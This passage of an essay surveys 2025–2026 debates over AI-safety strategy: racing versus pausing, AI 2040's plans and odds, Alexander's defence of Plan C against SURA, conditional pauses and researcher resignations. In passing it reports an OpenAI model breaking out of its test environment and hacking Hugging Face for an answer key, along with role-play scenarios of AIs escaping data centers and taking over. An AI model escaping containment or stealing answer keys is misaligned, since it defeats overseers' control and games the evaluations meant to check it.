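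Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, listed ten biases that might draw people to Plan 2 for bad reasons, including not wanting to look weird in front of friends, wanting to be wealthy, wanting to feel important, and being annoyed at people who keep trying to stop them. He hoped that Soares and Yudkowsky's book would make it easier to tell friends and powerful people that AI might kill everyone. Even then, he expected many people to stay where they were, because working at an AI company gives them a feeling of control. He thought it might help to define the remaining alignment problems so clearly that these people could feel useful working on those instead.

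If the conformity argument is right, it is a stronger objection to joining a community of racers than to publishing plans. Safety researchers worked beside ambitious colleagues at AI companies long before anyone wrote Plans C and D. A plan adds to the problem only to the extent that it leads more people to join those companies or stay at them, as Shlegeris's advice might.

### Whether planners are sincere

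Critics soon attacked the distinction between Type 2 and Type 3 from both directions. Arnold replied that there is "no clear line" between them. He thought the same person could hold an honest view and also have a bias, which might account for anything from 1% to 99% of what they do. He had talked to people who had followed the whole argument that alignment is hard but were not convinced, and they seemed sincere to him.

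Arnold's main opponent, the commenter TsviBT, doubted that there were many sincere planners. He pointed out that Arnold had met only people willing to talk to him, who were not the people deciding whether companies would keep building more capable AI. He also thought that anyone who publicly claims safe AGI is achievable should answer strong technical criticism of that claim, and that the people with most of the influence did not. Arnold's sample does leave out the decision-makers, so it supports his claim that sincere planners exist but not any claim about how many of the powerful planners are sincere.

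One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* also argued that the two plans conflict even for sincere people. The commenter saw a "direct tradeoff" because someone who is optimistic about alignment and not trying to stop the race has a reason to want to go faster. This fits Plan C better than Plan D, because a planner who expects a 45% chance of takeover gains nothing from reaching that point sooner. One reply was that a person can work on alignment and also give money to those trying to stop the race.

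### Replies from the supposed racers

Several people who seemed to belong in Camp A, or whom Tegmark might have put there, replied to him. The most concise of them was annoyed that Tegmark and others did not seem to understand a three-part position: trying for great global coordination, investing in safety for worlds where development is more rushed, and not asking a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. Someone who holds this position could sign the statement without contradiction. They would disagree with Tegmark only if he also wanted that developer to stop alone, which is not part of the statement.

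A LessWrong poll of about 30 people suggests that this combination is common there. A global pause had the strongest support, and a unilateral pause had almost none. The person who summarized the results warned of selection bias, and a group this small and self-selected cannot represent the field.

Boaz, a commenter who works at OpenAI, disagreed with the statement itself. He found it vague because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of how working on it differs from working on AI in general. The institute's own material supports him a little, since the preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most". He also feared that a prohibition would drive companies or states to develop AI in secret. He encouraged any OpenAI colleague who agreed with the statement to sign it and did not believe that signing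 would harm them professionally, although others replied that he could not guarantee this for the future. A person could oppose some bans for fear of secret development without wanting OpenAI to win.

Another commenter, who leaned towards Camp A, complained that halt advocates had not explained how their treaty would work while Russia was fighting a major war in Europe and China was preparing to invade Taiwan. Another wanted to keep pushing for superintelligence while spending a larger share of the money on safety, which fits Tegmark's description of a racer. The others mostly doubted that a ban would work, and Tegmark's label implies a motive they had not expressed.

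Arnold objected to the title because he thought it encouraged people to pick a side instead of examining a belief. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* raises the concern that calling sincere planners racers might push them closer to the real racers. If so, the accusation would strengthen the conformity it is meant to oppose. A defender of Tegmark answered that the old alliance had lumped together people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who do not, two groups with very different goals. Tegmark could have kept that distinction without dividing people into camps by asking only whether they support a prohibition.

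### The charge of providing cover

A commenter made the normalization charge most clearly in these discussions, calling the two plans "somewhat opposed, due to signaling effects". The commenter argued that people who work only on Plan 2 lead the public to think the risks are manageable. This "gives ammunition to the people who want to race", who can ask why so many experts are working on technical problems if the danger is as great as halt advocates claim. But a planner who also calls publicly for a stop takes away most of that ammunition, so the charge is a better reason for planners to sign statements than to stop planning.

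Under Tegmark's post, a commenter proposed instead dividing people into those who think alignment research is worth doing "even though it might provide cover for racing" and those who think the problem of cover is too severe. TsviBT rejected this division too, because he thought most of the influential people who claimed the first position actually supported racing. He would judge their sincerity by what they do where power is at stake, such as in company decisions, funding and hiring advice. People who write contingency plans could partly meet this test by recording what they told their employers and funders about a halt.

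Supporters of PauseAI, which campaigns for a global pause, were milder in the same thread. One commenter put PauseAI and ControlAI, another group campaigning against superintelligence, firmly in Camp B, and thought disputes over what should follow a moratorium were moot until one existed. A PauseAI member imagined an Anthropic employee who weighed the trade-offs differently but could still sign the statement, and wrote, "I strongly want to cooperate with that person and not sit in separate camps."

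Tegmark has since shifted his criticism from a camp to a single company, Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), he called "supposedly 'responsible' Anthropic" the guiltiest of the AI companies in pursuing AI that can build its own successors. He was supporting *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. Soares signed it, as did Irving, who defends conditional unilateral pauses. But so did Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, a founder of the "effective accelerationism" movement, which advocates faster AI development. Verdon would fit in neither of Tegmark's camps, since he wants the race and does not claim that it needs to be safe.

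## AI 2040, which recommends a slowdown and also describes the race branches

*AI 2040* fits neither of Tegmark's camps, since it recommends a slowdown but also describes what might happen if the United States races instead. Its structure answers much of the objection to contingency plans, because the slowdown gives the paper its title and takes up most of the text, while the race branches are short and presented as worse.

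In the AI 2040 scenario, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but the US and China make a deal in 2029 and it arrives in 2040 instead. Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explains the terms in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments forbid the very fast progress that could follow once AIs do AI research on their own. Developers have to publish what happens in the data centers where they train new models, which helps other companies and countries catch up. If the deal collapses, either side can disable the data centers built since it began, so that the added computing power doesn't speed up a resumed race. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses at AIs about as capable as the best human experts and uses them for alignment research. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

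The deal does not require the two governments to trust each other. In the assurance game described earlier, each state holds back only if it thinks its rival probably will too, and inspections would let each state check instead of guessing. *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

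AI 2040 recommends all this without expecting governments to do it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. He also thinks people in Washington know what is politically feasible today but are bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years. Alexander adds that political change tends to come in a crisis and to favor whoever has a plan ready. Halt advocates could make the same argument for a treaty, and writers who follow this advice need not limit their recommendations to what a racing government would accept.

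### Five options for a president

AI dominates the 2028 presidential election in the scenario, and a flowchart shows the policies the candidates debate. Kokotajlo explained the flowchart on a Lawfare podcast in August. Plan D is to race at full speed. Plan C would give up only a few months of the US lead over China, because he estimates that lead at about six months and the government still wants to win. Plan B's measures against China range from strict export controls to cyber sabotage to military strikes.

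Plans A and S both need a deal with China. As an example of Plan S, the shutdown, the AI Futures Project links to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The paper includes the full text of a possible treaty that would prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

In the short stories that accompany alternatives B, C and D, the US and China negotiate, but the talks fail because the US won't let China check whether the US is complying. The race therefore follows from an American decision that a president could have made differently. This conflicts with the claim, which Tegmark attributes to Camp A, that capitalism or China makes the race inevitable.

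Other choices make the race branches less of a warning than they could have been. Kokotajlo pointed out on the podcast that the flowchart leaves out the option of the US slowing down alone and hoping that China follows. A reader of the chart may conclude that a country without a deal has to race. The stories also stop early. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one author explained that he went into less detail on the alternatives and left their endings ambiguous. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

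AI 2040 supports its ranking with some evidence from about 100 role-playing exercises. Most began a few months before AI took over AI research, with no deal in place. The players usually raced, and by the end the AIs could easily have seized power if they were misaligned. About ten games began with an informal agreement between the US and China, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of them, though, governments limited computing power without monitoring its use and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. The authors designed these games, so the results show what the players found plausible but are little evidence of how governments would behave.

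### The odds

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at between 5% and 20%. Kevin Frazier, host of the Lawfare podcast, cited more exact estimates, which had changed within a month of publication. In July, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Afterward, the estimate for Plan A rose from 15% to 18% and the estimate for Plan D fell from 30% to 20%. Frazier gave no separate figures for Plans B, C and S, which, together with anything missing from the flowchart, must account for the remaining 62%, up from 55%.

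AI 2040 recommends a plan that its authors think has less than a one-in-five chance. Mowshowitz quotes Greenblatt, one of those authors, as saying that Plan A isn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. Even with the slowdown in the title, an official who reads both the plan and the odds learns that well-informed people expect no deal, just as a reader of Greenblatt's earlier ranking would.

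The estimates at least moved towards a deal. A petition released after the scenario also encouraged Kokotajlo. In it, about 1,000 employees of AI companies said that governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it, and he took this as a sign that the companies were turning away from Plan D. Nobody has shown that *AI 2040* contributed to these changes, and the Hugging Face incident is a more obvious cause. But if publishing the race branches made racing more acceptable, the effect was too small to stop opinion inside the companies from moving the other way.

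Kokotajlo's risk estimates suggest how much harm the race branches could do. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, and he thinks that losing control is more likely than not in a race. If things go well 85% of the time under Plan A and 45% of the time in a race, each percentage point that the scenario adds to the chance of a deal raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.4 points. If a racing government learns enough from the race branches to improve its chances by one point, the overall chance rises by about 0.8 points, given an 82% chance of no deal. A two-point fall in the chance of a deal would cancel that gain. Publishing Plan A alone would have avoided that risk, but readers would have had nothing to compare it with.

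### The race with China

Richard Ngo, who had helped to improve the scenario before publication, criticized its emphasis on a race with China. As Kokotajlo summarizes the criticism, AI 2040 inadvertently reinforces a harmful narrative and might do better to deny that this is a race in the ordinary sense, since a country that comes first would lose control of its AI and win nothing. Larsen, who led the project, replied that people already think and talk about AI as a race, especially in Washington. Mowshowitz, who has disliked the race framing for years, agreed with Larsen and thought most readers would dismiss a scenario that ignored the distrust between the US and China.

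Kokotajlo gave Lawfare the same defense, saying the group wanted to start from policymakers' current positions and then show them a way out. But he said of Ngo, "maybe he's right about that."

Plenty of evidence supports Larsen's premise, including President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins, but a commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted it. The commenter argued that politicians see AI and China as completely separate issues, and that only someone who already believes in a race to superintelligence connects them. The scenario assumes that the country's leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's framework by 2028. If the commenter is right, AI 2040 is teaching some politicians to see a race where they had not seen one. The commenter's only evidence was that rivalry with China does not seem to determine American policy elsewhere, for instance in Iran or Venezuela.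 Larsen and the commenter could each be right about different people, since the officials who handle chip exports probably connect AI with China more readily than a member of Congress who worries about jobs.

Even if everyone in Washington already talks about a race, that doesn't show that repeating the idea is harmless. Officials expect technology lobbyists to invoke a race with China, and they may give the idea more weight when it comes from people who want a slowdown. On the other hand, *AI 2040* describes the race as a danger, and in GovAI's survey experiment a warning about an arms race reduced support for military AI. *AI 2040* also makes Ngo's point by listing loss of control first among the dangers, though he would have had the paper start from it.

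The race framing affected one important part of AI 2040's plot. Congress passes minor reforms, but nothing seriously changes the situation until there is a deal with China. Kokotajlo now regrets this and thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, because Chinese officials would take the request more seriously from a government that had already made some sacrifices. Chinese developers would catch up slightly, but much of their progress depends on American progress, so a slower US would slow them too. The original scenario could have supported the common argument against domestic rules that America must not act until China does. The correction came in interviews, which will reach only some of the scenario's readers.

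### When Plan B applies

The flowchart arranges the five plans by speed, not by the order in which a government should try them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that, for each race branch, one can imagine the US either starting with that plan or falling back on it after talks fail. A hawkish reader could therefore choose Plan B at once.

The group later ruled this out for its own recommendation. In December 2026 one of the co-authors, Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answered an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, with whom the group disagrees about how far a country can reduce the risk without international coordination. Lifland gave this order:

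1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as Plan A or Plan S.
3. "If, and only if" the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down. This is Plan B.

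The first step is close to the conditional unilateral pause that Irving defends, and it fills the gap in the July flowchart. The last step requires that talks have failed and that China is determined to race, and the second condition matters a great deal. In the scenario's race branches, the talks fail because the US refuses inspections. That would meet the first condition but would not show whether China was determined to race, so an American government that had refused inspections could not honestly claim Lifland's support for sabotage.

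A president who wants to move to Plan B can describe almost any failed negotiation as proof of Chinese bad faith, and Lifland names no test or outside body to judge that claim. Publishing the fallback could also affect the talks. Chinese negotiators who expect sabotage if they refuse have a reason to accept a deal, but also to hide computing power before negotiations start, which would make any deal harder to verify. The wording puts coordination first as clearly as it could, but it appears in a blog post five months after the scenario, where someone who knows only the flowchart won't find it.

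### Telling a forecast from a recommendation

Many readers, including Ngo, found it hard to tell which parts of *AI 2040* the authors want and which they only expect. Kokotajlo felt "a bit bad" about this. The group had noticed the problem before publication and could have delayed the launch to do more about it. Larsen pointed readers to a supplement that separates the two. Kokotajlo treats everything except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. For example, the US in the scenario pays its citizens a larger share of the wealth from AI than it pays foreigners. The authors expect this but would prefer equal shares in the long run.

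This confusion could help normalize a race. By Kokotajlo's rule, the years in which the US keeps racing before the 2029 deal are a forecast, but someone who reads the whole scenario as advice could conclude that the plan includes racing until then.

Critics had made a related complaint about *AI 2027*, which was purely a forecast. Millions of people, including Vice President Vance, read its story of an AI race, and critics feared that the story could help bring that race about, since a government that finds it convincing may start preparing to win. The scenario also offered such a government few alternatives. Mowshowitz notes that critics faulted it for lacking a practical path forward.

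Kokotajlo defends this kind of forecast by arguing that people need to work through the futures that seem most likely as well as the ones they want. Someone who hopes to muddle through should have to describe what that would look like, and *AI 2027* is one such description. He thinks its popularity improved the debate. *AI 2040* also supplies the recommendation that *AI 2027* lacked. The earlier scenario may still have encouraged some racing.

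Mowshowitz calls the predictions in *AI 2027* remarkably accurate so far, but that can't settle whether the forecast fulfilled itself, since a self-fulfilling forecast would look accurate too. The timing is more informative, because the length of the coding tasks that AIs can complete, one of the trends behind the forecast, had been growing for years before publication. Washington was also already trying to stay ahead of China in AI under President Biden. *AI 2027* may have hardened expectations of a race that some officials already held.

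### Critics who want more than Plan A

Some halt advocates think the recommended plan is itself too close to a race because it still ends in superintelligence after about a decade. One commenter in the AI Futures Project's LessWrong discussion wanted a ban on creating and deploying new models, and put the chance of extinction or a loss of real human control at 98% if AI companies kept advancing in anything like their present way. The commenter also objected to publishing research, since somebody might discover a method efficient enough to build dangerous AI on modest hardware. Someone replied that Plan A also includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. An author was open to stricter limits if the political will appeared, but worried that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

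A contributor to the project preferred either a shutdown lasting more than 25 years or a version of Plan A that severely restricts the supply of chips, which might gain 15 to 30 years. The authors did not strongly defend their ranking, and one wrote that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

AI 2040 favors Plan A mainly because agreements break down. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and that Russia and the US let their last major nuclear arms treaty expire in 2026. If a shutdown ended after 15 years with alignment unsolved, the race would resume, perhaps with better technology. Kokotajlo said he might switch to advocating something like Plan S if it turned out to be more feasible and more stable. The disagreement is therefore largely about which agreements are feasible and would last, and neither side has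 much evidence about agreements on a technology like this one.

Soares doubts the central step of Plan A, in which people work on alignment with the help of AIs. He expects them to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to listen to it. But he wrote that attempting Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal", because if humanity were especially competent and lucky, it might notice the warning signs during Plan A and switch to Plan S.

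Events in the authors' exercises fit both halves of this verdict. In one game, the AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players acting as chief executives told the AIs to go faster. In many others, national leaders let the situation get out of hand, then agreed to shut everything down after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data center, usually too late. If real leaders behaved similarly, Plan A would be valuable to someone like Soares because it would slow events enough for leaders to reverse course in time. Plans C and D leave only months for that.

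### What survived in the retelling

Press coverage and public reactions suggest that people remember the slowdown more than the race branches. Axios led with slowing down, then mentioned the proposed deal with China, transparency and spreading power across more companies and countries. It did not mention Plans B, C, D or S. A much longer written summary of the 80,000 Hours interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) also concentrates on Plan A and does not mention any race branch. Mowshowitz listed five messages that he expected to dominate discussion, none of which was advice for a race: slow down, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, be ready to destroy it if the deal fails, and expect enormous change anyway.

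Even hostile readers of *AI 2040* mostly exaggerated how much restraint it recommends. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok summed up the plan as "pause and let us figure out what to do", and Larsen had to explain that it involves scaling quickly to the level of top human experts before the long pause. The misreading that most frustrated Kokotajlo was that the plan calls for a single global regulator, when each country would regulate its own companies. Greenblatt's 2025 post describes a similar range of plans, but its machine-written abstract ends with the post's advice to work on Plans C and D, whereas *AI 2040* has its preferred plan in the title.

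The Axios report changed the message in a different way. It said that, according to the researchers, people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. AI 2040 treats a shutdown as a serious option that might prove better than its own plan, and the main doubt it raises is how long a shutdown would last. The report left out the race branches, but it also left out Plan S, so a reader would not learn that anyone involved thought superintelligence could be stopped.

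## The 2026 dispute over Scott Alexander's defence of Plan C

*AI 2040* put a slowdown in its title and kept its race branches short. Alexander's *Against SURA*, published on 31 October 2026, was mainly a defence of Plan C, in which the safety-minded companies stay ahead and use their lead to work on alignment. He still named a global pause as his first choice, but he thought that people who wanted one had begun to give advice that would ruin Plan C as a fallback. Critics replied throughout November, and he answered one of them on X.

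### What Alexander was attacking

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition of SURA, or "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". It covers people, companies and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious problem, and makes a demand of each:

- Companies must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
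- Employees should quit, whether they work on alignment or on capabilities, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own, even if they expect other countries to keep racing.

Alexander adds that supporters of SURA consider this "the only ethical course" and have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Because his definition includes the lack of a contingency plan, it excludes anyone who asks a company to stop and also says what it should do if nobody follows.

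Alexander's critics used the term SURA more loosely than he did. Mowshowitz describes it as calling on countries and companies to stop, and on employees to quit, even if others do not. Vitalik Buterin describes only the employee's part, which is to leave at once and then explain the danger to the media and governments. Neither description rules out having a fallback, so some of the replies defend a position that Alexander had not attacked.

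Alexander thought the essay was necessary because of how he sees the movement's history. In his view, the traditional strategy was to support a pause while preparing for its failure. He thinks SURA has gained support since ChatGPT's release and become a consensus among rationalists and effective altruists, the communities from which much of AI safety research grew.

Mowshowitz denies that these communities agree on working exclusively for a pause. The LessWrong poll of about 30 people a year earlier had found almost no support for a unilateral pause. In November 2026, readers of the same forum gave 438 points to a defense of unilateral pauses that end if nobody follows, although people also upvote posts for being well argued. Opinion may have moved, as Alexander says, but he may have misjudged how far.

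### How a campaign for a pause might spoil the fallback

Mowshowitz summarizes the main argument in terms he thinks Alexander would accept. A global pause is the best outcome, but it probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures that go well are ones in which Plan C worked. A pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology to check compliance, while Plan C needs companies that care about alignment. A campaign that persuades the most careful companies to stop and their most careful employees to leave removes the people Plan C depends on. Alexander also thinks SURA makes a pause less likely.

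That share of good futures depends on how well Plan C would work. Suppose a global pause has a 15% chance of happening and would end well 85% of the time. Plan C then accounts for three quarters of the good outcomes if it would end well 45% of the time, but only one quarter if it would end well 5% of the time. Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point and accepts it because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. He also respects people who think Plan C is almost sure to fail.

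*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) makes an economic version of the argument. The AI startup Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company. He argues that companies can reduce the risk by monitoring their models more closely during training or by delaying when something looks dangerous. Both cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up, and all of them would take more risks.

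Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, the leading companies have less reason to pause now, but also less reason to protect every month of their lead, because a company that lost three months in 2026 would have years to regain them before it needed them.

Mowshowitz starts from the opposite presumption, that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell others to stop too, unless they have an unusually good reason to continue. Alexander tries to supply such a reason with his argument about Plan C. Mowshowitz accepts much of that argument for the world as a whole but doubts that it settles what any one person or group should do. The world may need people working on both plans, but that doesn't determine which one a particular engineer should join.

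Alexander agrees that Plan C would suffer if every safety-minded employee quit, but he is unsure about the effect of a few more resignations. He expects reasonable calls to stop to help even Plan C on balance. If five of a company's 100 alignment researchers resigned in public, its managers might respond by raising the share of computing power for safety from 5% to 6%. The remaining 95 would then have a fifth more computing power and might well achieve more than the original 100. The managers might instead decide that safety researchers are troublemakers and stop hiring them, which would harm Plan C as Alexander fears. Either response is plausible, and the result probably depends on how much the company needs the people who threaten to leave.

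### Buterin's test

Buterin's complaint was more personal, because he had admired Alexander since his teens and based his objection on Alexander's own essays from the 2010s. He learned from them to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. The essays also distinguished asymmetric weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric weapons such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite of these ideals, though he claims only medium confidence in his whole argument.

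The first part of Plan C goes wrong if everyone follows it. In a simple hypothetical case, two companies are on course to build dangerously capable AI in 24 months, and each is convinced that it is the responsible one. If only one speeds up and gets there in 18 months, it has six months to spend on safety. If both get there in 18 months, neither has a lead, and the world has six fewer months to prepare. Racing helps the careful company only if its rival does not copy it, and a careless company could use the same method.

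But Plan C has a second part, in which the safety-minded companies pause together at the brink. If both companies follow that part too, they stop at 18 months with no competitor close behind and can take as long as they need. Plan C as a whole therefore comes close to passing Buterin's test, provided the companies recognize each other as safety-minded and keep the agreement.

Buterin doubts that the companies would agree to pause. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his warning that Plan C could create mistrust among the safety-focused companies. Each would have spent years trying to get ahead and would know that a rival could gain a great deal by continuing in secret. Alexander concedes in his answer that the companies might fail to agree on a pause. Plan C would then have sped everyone up without producing a pause.

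The test also applies to calls to stop. If every company stopped when asked, the result would be safe, so SURA passes easily. But a moral appeal works best on the people most willing to listen. If it persuades the careful companies and leaves the careless ones training, it mainly hurts the side Alexander wants to win. He objects to this in the answer Pace quotes. He favors win-win bargaining, first among everyone, including governments, and otherwise among the safety-minded companies. If the bargaining fails, he does not think the next step should be pressuring the better side to "unilaterally surrender".

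Buterin would question how anyone knows which side is better. He suggests that in the average conflict, both groups may have good reason to think they are right. In that case, a group that shows its opponents no mercy does as much damage as a selfish one. This is a good argument against trusting a company's opinion of itself, but a weaker one against comparing companies at all, because an outsider can check whether a company tests its models for dangerous behavior and acts on the results.

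Part of Buterin's objection is about power, and it would remain even if alignment were easy. The first company to build a perfectly obedient superintelligence could decide a great deal for everyone. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) says he doesn't want safety to depend on one laboratory with a decisive lead. His alternatives include stronger defenses spread across society, cryptographic checks, international oversight and wider access to models with public weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Many halt advocates would dislike that last idea, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Buterin rejects Plan C without agreeing with them about what should replace it.

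### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving accused Alexander of attacking a strawman and of admitting as much deep in his essay. The unilateral pause that Irving defends works like this:

1. A frontier developer announces that it has stopped capability research. It may stop only its frontier training runs, or smaller experiments aimed at capabilities as well.
2. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It offers to adapt and strengthen the definition with other companies and countries later.
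3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them.
4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, it resumes training.

The proposal avoids most of the damage Alexander fears. The company keeps its employees, its existing models and its income from customers, and if it has to resume racing, it still has a lead, though a shorter one. The proposal also fits badly into Alexander's division of plans, because the company first stops alone, as SURA demands, and then moves towards a global pause if others follow or back to Plan C if they don't.

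A company that pauses uses up its lead while its rivals continue. Whether pausing is worthwhile depends on how likely others are to follow and on how much the company would have achieved with the lead later. The table uses invented figures for a company with a six-month lead. The last two columns show how likely others must be to follow for pausing to be better than continuing to race.

| | Chance of a good outcome if all pause | If the company races with its full lead | If it resumes after three months alone | If it stops for good alone | Chance of others following needed for a three-month pause | Chance needed for a permanent stop |
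|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone hopeful about alignment | 80% | 50% | 44% | 30% | 17% | 40% |
| Someone pessimistic about it | 60% | 5% | 4.5% | 3% | 0.9% | 3.5% |

For the hopeful person, a three-month pause loses 6 points if it fails and gains 30 if it succeeds, so it is worth trying when the chance that others follow is above one in six (6/36). A permanent stop loses 20 points if nobody follows, so the chance must be above two in five. Someone with these views could agree with Alexander about SURA and with Irving about a short pause. The pessimist would accept either kind of stop even if the chance of success were very small, because they would lose so little by leaving the race.

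These figures count each month of lead as equally useful, whenever the company uses it. A defender of Plan C could reply that a month at the brink is worth more than a month now, because much more capable AIs could then help with alignment research. But the staff whom Irving would move to alignment would also make some progress during the pause. Rivals who learn from the leader's models would also slow down a little, so the company would lose less than three months of its lead.

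The lead may also be too small for Plan C to help much. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to use up. A company with so short a lead can't pause for three months and stay in front. But if it fell behind, it would lose only a few weeks of safety work at the critical point, plus whatever influence depends on being in front.

Irving also disputes that getting companies to agree to a conditional pause is strictly easier than getting them to pause unconditionally. A conditional agreement requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which they tend not to do. For instance, a rival might announce a pause but continue with small experiments, and the others would have to decide whether that counted as a pause.

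His own proposal has the same difficulty at its last step, because before resuming, the company must judge whether others have followed. Its advantage over a promise to stop once everyone else does is that the company has already stopped training while it studies unclear evidence. But a company that is losing money every week will be tempted to conclude early that nobody is following. In 2023, a commenter made this objection to Hubinger's conditional pauses. A published date for the decision, or an outside body to make it, would reduce the temptation.

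A real pause would also give rivals better evidence than an essay could that a company is willing to hold back. In the assurance game described earlier, rivals have more reason to believe a company that gives up months of its lead than one that only states a preference. Lifland wants the United States to pause first for the same reason.

### Whether resigning helps

The second demand in SURA concerns individual employees, and a recent example was Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In the article's copy, the first post had 172 million views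 and 801,000 likes. Views count how often X displayed the post, so fewer people read it.

One assumption that Alexander says could justify SURA is that quitting raises awareness. Mowshowitz considers this obviously correct, and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic supports him, but only on awareness. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that the resignation also led Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, to say that Coxon was correct and admit that the company had no plan yet.

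Attention can produce opposition as well as support. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of attacks that accuse former employees and others who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Several politicians and the White House have been receptive to these arguments. Johnston thinks industry insiders and political groups promoted much of the backlash, which suggests that they saw the warnings as a threat. Alexander could still point to the backlash as a sign that an awareness campaign can harden resistance to a pause. Grace is less worried about involving the public, which she thinks some of her colleagues treat as a wild god that nobody should awaken.

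It is harder to tell from this case whether awareness brings a pause closer. The US and China announced their dialogue on superintelligence the same month, but they had many other reasons to talk, and OpenAI's model had hacked Hugging Face in July, so no one can isolate the effect of a single resignation. Greenblatt's estimates implied that a resignation from a small safety team would need a few percent chance of causing a slowdown to be worthwhile. A resignation that millions of people hear about is more likely than most to have that chance, but few will get that much attention, and a tenth in the same month would probably get less than the first.

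Coxon's job also matters because he worked on making models more capable, so his departure did not directly shrink Anthropic's alignment team. A person could advise capability researchers to leave and alignment researchers to stay, which would slow a company down without making it more careless. Neither side's position fits that advice well. Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, both groups should quit, while Plan C depends on both staying, because the capability researchers maintain the lead that the alignment researchers are supposed to use.

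Hubinger's reply suggests that staying and speaking out may be another option, but its effect on what other people think acceptable is uncertain. When a senior researcher publicly agrees that his company is gambling with people's lives but keeps working there, some readers will conclude that the situation is an emergency. Others may conclude that a decent person can know this and stay, though Coxon's resignation left less room for that conclusion.

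He also wrote that executives and senior researchers often express fear in private but soften their wording in the press to sound sensible. This makes the race look more acceptable to their profession than it is. A resignation can correct that impression, but the person must first have joined. Far fewer people would have listened to Coxon if he had never worked at a frontier company.

### Ukraine, Twitter and the second militia

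In his answer to Buterin, Alexander offered four analogies for a person who helps the better side of a bad contest, and admitted that none was perfect. Pace quoted them in December and answered with four of his own, each ending in a question to the reader. The table lists the conduct at issue in each analogy and the assumption about AI behind it.

| Case | What it is meant to show | What it assumes about the race |
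|---|---|---|
| Alexander: voting for Democrats as the lesser evil | Good citizens shouldn't stop voting or donating, and the better candidates shouldn't drop out | One side will win whatever happens, and everyone survives either result |
| Alexander: Ukraine | A good country stuck in a war shouldn't surrender, and its soldiers shouldn't desert | The better side did not start the contest, and its efforts mainly endanger the aggressor |
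| Alexander: nuclear weapons | A country shouldn't give up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs | Possessing the technology is fairly safe and deters the enemy |
| Alexander: Twitter | Good people shouldn't leave a bad platform to bad people | Taking part improves the place and adds almost nothing to the harm |
| Pace: two militias in Mexico | A government that stops one coup should also arrest those who planned to seize power first | Some authority can stop both sides, and good intentions don't excuse the attempt |
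| Pace: two nuclear stockpiles | A country that threatens extinction to forestall another's threat deserves punishment too | The better side's weapon can also kill everyone |
| Pace: two lethal social media platforms | Nobody should join a deadly platform because its owners promise to fix it later | The careful competitor does the same damage until it stops to make repairs |
| Pace: two companies building doomsday devices | An employee should leave when a safety company starts building one as well | The better company had a safe alternative and is only slightly more careful |

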